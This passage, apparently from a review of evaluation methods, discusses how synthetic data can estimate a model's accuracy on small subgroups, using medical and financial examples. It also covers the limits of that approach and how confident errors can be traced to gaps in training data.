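The researchers tested the method on five medical and financial datasets, using large sets of unseen real data to measure the true accuracy. For subgroups defined by two attributes, the estimates were off by an average of 11.9 points with synthetic test cases and 20.3 points with the real test cases alone. That is a substantial improvement, but an error of 12 points could still hide a serious problem. They suggest training several generators and comparing their results to show how uncertain an estimate is.

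A model can also perform similarly overall on synthetic and real images. *Demographically-Conditioned Synthetic Medical Images for Bias Mitigation and Bias Detection* (2026) compared a disease classifier's results on 16,761 real images and the same number of synthetic ones. The share of diseased cases the classifier found differed by less than 1%, and its precision and two similar measures differed by 1.8 to 3.5 points. The synthetic images' usefulness for testing a subgroup depended on the subgroup's size.

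The main danger is that the generator has the same gap as the model it is testing. In the earlier worked example, a model that added up the separate effects of age and rural residence predicted a 62% risk for older rural patients, when the true risk was 10%. A generator that learned the same pattern would give 62% of its synthetic older rural patients a complication, and the model would appear perfectly calibrated on these synthetic patients. Several generators trained on the same data could all make this mistake, so comparing them might not reveal it.

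Generators do misrepresent small groups. *MedEqualizer* (2025) trained three generators on hospital records. One, CTGAN, produced far too few older white women who had survived, while the other two produced about the right number or too many. van Breugel and colleagues also use CTGAN, but they can request as many members of a subgroup as they need, so unrealistic individuals are a bigger problem for them than a wrong total. They warn that the method may fail when a subgroup has only a handful of real cases. *Should I use Synthetic Data for That?* (2026) points out that a developer without real data from the target population can't tell whether adding synthetic training data has worked.

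### From an error to its cause

A person can confirm that a confident answer is wrong without knowing what caused the error. Lakkaraju and colleagues knew why their classifier mislabelled white dogs because they had removed the white dogs from its training data. Someone who searches a closed model for errors doesn't know what its training data left out.

Suppose a hospital searches for confident errors in a model it has bought and finds 12 among 20 older rural women. The training data may have contained few such women, or it may have contained many whose complications nobody recorded because they later went to a different hospital. The outcome may also depend on home visits, which the model has no information about. More records of the same kind would help only if the training data contained few of these women. Van Breugel and colleagues caution that a low score for a subgroup doesn't prove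 that the data are biased against it. For some subjects, counts in open collections of text offer a rough check on rarity, but no such collection exists for the hospital's patients.

Retraining a model on cases like those it got wrong helps test whether gaps in its training data caused the errors. Lippmann, Spaan and Yang (2024), in *Illuminating Blind Spots of Language Models with Targeted Agent-in-the-Loop Synthetic Data*, had people and a language model study confident errors, suggest what the errors had in common and write new training examples to match. Retraining on these examples reduced confident errors by 19% on average, and accuracy stayed about the same. The language model's examples reduced confident errors by 22%, compared with 16% for the examples people wrote.

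This suggests that the classifiers lacked useful examples, but not that any particular group had been rare in their training data. The researchers acknowledge that their evidence about the underlying gaps is indirect, except in a preliminary test with gaps they had created. To find out whether rarity caused the hospital's 12 errors, the developer would need to run a controlled experiment, like those on classifiers, that changes only the number of older rural women in the training data.
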